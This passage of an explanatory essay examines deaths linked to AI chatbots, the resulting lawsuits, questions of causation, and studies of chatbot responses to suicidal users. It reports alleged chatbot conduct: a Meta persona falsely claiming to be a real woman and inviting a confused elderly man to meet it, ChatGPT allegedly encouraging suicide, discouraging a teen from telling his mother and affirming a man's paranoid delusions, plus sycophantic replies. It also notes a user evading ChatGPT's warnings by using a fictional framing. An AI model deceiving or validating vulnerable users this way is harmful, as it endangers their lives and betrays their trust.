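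The deaths probably weren't the main reason for the company's collapse. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration to the court. The company spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have lost money even without the lawsuits. Legal costs added to the losses, and the ban on minors presumably drove away some of its keenest users.

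### A death in 2023 that became known in 2025

A 13-year-old girl in Colorado died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Setzer, after long conversations with several Character.AI chatbots. She had told one, based on Hero from the video game *Omori*, about her suicidal thoughts. Other chatbots, some based on characters from children's series, had sexually explicit conversations with her and often started them. Her family sued in September 2025. The January 2026 settlements covered the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

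Her death fell in the year Marcus had named, but nobody checking his prediction at the end of 2023 could have counted it, because its link to a chatbot became public only 22 months after she died. Pierre's death was in the press within weeks, and Setzer's led to a lawsuit after eight months. Many people therefore heard of Setzer's death as the first linked to Character.AI, although she died before him. There may be even earlier deaths whose families never looked at the conversations, or looked and told nobody.

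Publicity can also reveal more cases. Jain estimates that about 250 people have contacted her organisation since May 2024 about harms they attribute to chatbots, from lost sleep to suicide. That number doesn't measure how common such harm is, because it depends on who has heard of her work. For the same reason, a rise in chatbot-linked deaths after 2024 doesn't necessarily mean that chatbots became more dangerous.

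Both teenagers had also reportedly written "I will shift" over and over in their notebooks. The phrase comes from reality shifting, an online practice of trying to move one's mind into another world, often a fictional one. The practice is older than Character.AI, so the teenagers may have gotten the idea of leaving for a character's world elsewhere. But an app in which the character answers and says it is waiting could have made the idea much more persuasive, and a chatbot could plausibly contribute to a death in this way even if it didn't originate the wish.

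### Thongbue Wongbandue's journey

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, set out to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona he had been chatting with romantically. The chatbot had repeatedly told him it was real and had given him an address in New York. He had been having episodes of confusion since the start of the year, and his family tried to stop him from going. He fell while hurrying to catch a train, injured his head and neck, and died on 28 March after three days on life support.

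The danger to Wongbandue came from the chatbot's false claim to be a real woman, together with its invitation, which he acted on. The chatbot did not encourage self-harm, so a filter for suicidal language would not have flagged the conversation. ELIZA, by contrast, never claimed to be a person, though its users credited it with understanding. Garcia similarly alleged that Character.AI's characters claimed to be real and that her son believed them. This is harder to assess because he also wrote under invented names such as Daenero, which could suggest that he knew he was playing a role.

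It is easier to show that the chatbot made a difference to Wongbandue's death than to either teenager's. Without the invitation he would have had no reason to make that journey, whereas nobody knows what Setzer would have done without Character.AI. But the fall was an accident that could have happened on any hurried trip to a station. Lawyers ask first whether the harm would have happened anyway, and then whether it was the kind of harm that made the conduct dangerous. A suicide after months of talk about suicide is clearly that kind of harm, but it might have happened without the chatbot. In Wongbandue's case the first question is fairly easy to answer, and the argument would be about the second. There is a good case that his death was also that kind of harm, since sending a confused old man alone to a strange address is dangerous partly because he may get hurt on the way.

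His death fits Marcus's restated prediction, which was not limited to suicide, though it happened about fifteen months later than he predicted. The remedy is also simpler than in the other cases, because a company can forbid its characters to claim to be human or to invite people to meet them, whereas recognising despair in months of role-play is difficult.

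## Deaths linked to ChatGPT and Gemini, and the evidence on cause

Chai and Character.AI offered their chatbots as companions. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but in *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, Marcus counted at least eight wrongful-death suits against its maker, OpenAI, by January 2026. He wrote the post in response to the death of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old American. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had dealt with ChatGPT's serious mental-health problems and could relax its restrictions. Gordon died by suicide about two weeks later.

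In a later post, Marcus called his 2022 prediction "on-target" and compared himself to an Ursula K. Le Guin character whose bad dreams come true. His April 2023 post had concerned one man's death. The later one added murders, teenagers' deaths, and cases in which chatbots had apparently led users into delusion. In 2023 he had mostly ranked generative AI's dangers, but he was now increasingly convinced that the technology was not "on balance" a step forward for humanity.

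Marcus based that conclusion on the deaths and on an essay he pointed readers to about the damage to social institutions. The deaths alone could not support it, because weighing harms against benefits also requires an estimate of the benefits. It is hard to tell from the number of lawsuits whether things were getting worse, as he said. The most useful detail the post adds is that Gordon had reportedly tried to resist the chatbot's encouragement to die.

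### Austin Gordon

Gordon started using ChatGPT in early 2023, mainly for silly stories and jokes with his partner, Megan Jones, according to 404 Media's *Tell Everyone*. On Valentine's Day 2024 he told it that he loved it, to see how it would reply, and it answered that it appreciated him too. In May 2024 OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o, which the company later found too sycophantic. When Gordon told ChatGPT in 2025 that he loved it, it replied that it loved him too. After he broke up with Jones, it promised that he could keep talking to it whatever he did.

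This is a rare comparison of how an older and a newer model replied to much the same message from the same man. It fits the view that a chatbot's affection comes from its design. But it consists of only two replies, and by 2025 Gordon had confided in ChatGPT for months, which could have made any model's tone warmer. ChatGPT also did not approve of everything he wanted, since it advised him against trying to get back together with Jones.

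His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI in January 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to die and turned a children's book he loved into a lullaby about death. OpenAI called the case tragic and said it was reviewing the filings and continuing to work on recognising distress and guiding people towards help.

In the Belgian case, Pierre may have already been set on dying and led an agreeable chatbot along. Gordon's resistance suggests that he did not lead his. If the complete logs confirm that he argued for staying alive and the chatbot argued against it, they would be stronger evidence of influence than anything La Libre printed about Pierre. However, suicidal people are often ambivalent, so Gordon might have argued with himself in much the same way without a chatbot. His mother's lawyers also chose the passages that were made public, and he was grieving for a relationship at the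 time.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman that August. By their account, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and started telling it about his suicidal thoughts in November. They say ChatGPT encouraged him to think positively at first, but from January it gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and helped him with a farewell note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages but no one acted on them, and that before releasing GPT-4o the company had removed a safeguard that ended such conversations.

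OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people, and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. According to the company, he had also found information on a suicide website and another AI platform, got around ChatGPT's warnings by pretending his questions were about a fictional character, and broken the terms of use.

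Much of this is compatible with what his parents allege, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and give dangerous information in the next. The referrals do show that ChatGPT often recognised the danger. Marcus had described a different failure in 2022, when he argued that nobody could build in a check. OpenAI had built one, but the conversation continued despite it. The company had conceded in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

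Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it unlikely that ChatGPT gave him the idea, but they don't show whether it made him worse. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so it need not have been the only cause. OpenAI's point about other websites is stronger, because information he could easily have found elsewhere probably made less difference.

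That point doesn't address the allegation that ChatGPT talked Adam out of confiding in his mother. A web page would not have done that, and a parent who knew might have got him treatment. OpenAI replies that Adam told ChatGPT he had already reached out to people close to him and that they had ignored him. Much of the argument about cause may therefore depend on what his family and friends knew, and when. This may be why OpenAI asked the family for a list of people who attended his memorial services, a request their lawyer called despicable.

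### Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology executive, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, at her home in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then died by suicide. He believed she was spying on him and trying to poison him. He had posted many of his conversations with ChatGPT online. In them, ChatGPT told him that he was not insane and that his risk of delusion was near zero. It affirmed his claim that his mother had tried to drug him through his car's air vents, and agreed that a restaurant receipt contained symbols connecting her with a demon.

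First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI that December. The bank alleges that ChatGPT accepted every delusional idea Soelberg began to form and expanded it into a world of conspiracies against him. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking. Much as in Gordon's case, it said it would review the filings and was improving how ChatGPT responds to distress.

Police reports of Soelberg's drinking, suicide threats and suicide attempts go back to late 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release. The conversations he posted contain no discussion of killing his mother. The estate's argument depends on his having acted on a belief that ChatGPT endorsed, which is plausible because that belief gave him a reason to fear her. As in Pierre's case, the complete logs would be needed to determine who raised the idea first.

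OpenAI argued that Raine misused ChatGPT, but it has no obvious equivalent argument in the case of Adams, who never used the product or agreed to its terms. The company can still argue that Soelberg's illness and his own decision caused her death.

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American, died by suicide in October 2025 after long conversations with Google's Gemini. His father alleges in a wrongful-death suit that Gemini had convinced Gavalas he was on a covert mission to free his sentient AI wife. Google responded that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times.

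### The courts in December 2026

No court is known to have found a chatbot company liable for a user's death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, describes families still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

The Raine case is now part of a larger proceeding. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate the California suits over ChatGPT, which then numbered twelve, and paused them until a trial judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and Adams's estate opposed it, perhaps because joining later cases was likely to delay theirs. In July, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits, that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more,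 and that the litigation could last for years.

The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that 33 cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman by December. OpenAI argues that strict product liability doesn't apply to ChatGPT because it is a service. The judge in the Garcia case sided partly with the family on this question.

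The lawyers who asked for coordination pointed out that their eight cases all involved the same version of ChatGPT, GPT-4o. That version may have been unusually dangerous, but it was also the one most people were using in 2025, so most deaths of ChatGPT users that year would have involved it anyway. One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, months after OpenAI introduced parental controls and retrained its models in late 2025. His father alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical discussions and romanticised death. If the logs show this, those changes were not enough.

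One suit that doesn't involve suicide concerns a 31-year-old woman in Seattle who died of an epileptic seizure in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to cut down her medication and wrote her a schedule for doing so. This case is closer than the others to the bad medical advice that worried Nabla's team in 2020. Cause should also be easier to establish, because doctors know that stopping epilepsy medication can bring on seizures.

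Soelberg's estate has sued separately in federal court over his own death. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt that suit in favour of the state case, which concerns Adams. According to the Daily Journal (2026), he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything. He did not decide the merits of the claims.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, and include suicide and violence among the examples of harm. A state can generally win a deception claim without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so a victory would not settle causation, the hardest question for the families. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it had built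 protections for teenagers that many other AI products lack (quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

### How many users are at risk

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations in a given week that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI used automated classifiers to produce these estimates and warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement could change the numbers considerably.

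The estimate shows that a very large number of people in danger talk to ChatGPT, which Marcus could only guess at in 2022, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT put them in danger. About one in twenty American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide each year, so any service of this size would have many such users. OpenAI also doesn't know what most of them did after they closed the app. The base-rate calculation applied earlier to Chai gives roughly 72,000 suicides a year among 800 million people even if ChatGPT has no effect, compared with a few dozen lawsuits. The number of deaths to which ChatGPT contributed could therefore be much higher or lower than the number of lawsuits.

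### How chatbots answer suicidal users

Researchers can test chatbots' replies more easily than they can follow users. For *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), McBain, Cantor and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide and had 13 clinicians rate how risky a direct answer to each would be. They then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, for a total of 9,000 replies. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions in the highest risk category, and ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered those in the lowest. Between those extremes, the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish low risk from high. Gemini was much less likely than the other two to answer directly, which is safer for some questions but unhelpful to someone who wants statistics or advice about a friend.

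These were single questions, asked outside a conversation. In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025) came closer to a developing crisis by sending 29 chatbots a series of messages from a simulated user whose risk rose step by step. No chatbot met their full standard for an adequate response, 15 met a looser one, and 14 were inadequate. Many of the failures concerned emergency numbers, which the chatbots often left out or gave for the wrong country. These failures matter, but they are much easier to fix than a chatbot arguing for suicide.

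Soelberg's case makes delusions as relevant as suicidal thoughts. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) tested models with messages that showed symptoms such as these. Human therapists responded appropriately to the same kinds of message far more often than the models, which sometimes went along with the delusions.

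OpenAI's results suggest that training helps. When it updated GPT-5 in October 2025, the company reported that the new version behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI set the standard itself and chose conversations in which its models tended to fail, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

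All of these tests measure what a chatbot writes, but a better reply helps only if it changes what the person does. They also use simulated users, usually over a few messages. The conversations in the Raine and Gordon cases went on for months, and none of these tests would have detected a safeguard that weakened over that time.

### What happens to users

In *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. Some of the other cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The true number is probably higher, because clinicians had no routine reason to ask about chatbots. But the notes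 only record that patients got worse while using chatbots, and people who are becoming manic or psychotic may also use chatbots more because of their illness.

Surveys have the same problem. Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed more than 20,000 people and found that daily users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. They asked about use and mood at the same time, so depression may have led people to use chatbots rather than resulted from using them.

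Randomized experiments can separate cause from correlation. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used it more tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. However, participants chose how long to talk, so that result is only a correlation, and the study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

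*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) did have a comparison group. The researchers gave 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders access to Therabot, a chatbot fine-tuned for therapy, and put another 104 on a waiting list. After four weeks, depressive symptoms among the depressed users had fallen by 51% on average, clearly more than on the waiting list. This is good evidence that a chatbot can help, and Weizenbaum and McCarthy had no evidence of this kind. But staff monitored Therabot's conversations and could step in, which nobody did for Raine or Gordon.

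None of these studies was large enough to measure deaths. At a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, researchers would have to follow about 270,000 users and as many non-users for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the rate. Detecting a 10% rise would take about 18 million people in each group. Only the companies have that many users, and they would still have to find out which users had died. They could compare similar users who received different versions of a model, since they rarely release an update to everyone at once.

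In the study of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said, without being asked directly, that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. That makes it less likely that a question prompted their answer, but all of the students were current users, so the study could not include anyone whom Replika had driven away or failed to keep alive. Like Pierre's widow, the students can't know what would have happened without the chatbot. A suicide that a chatbot prevents seldom reaches a court or a newspaper, so the public record could look much as it does now even if chatbots had saved more people than they had harmed.
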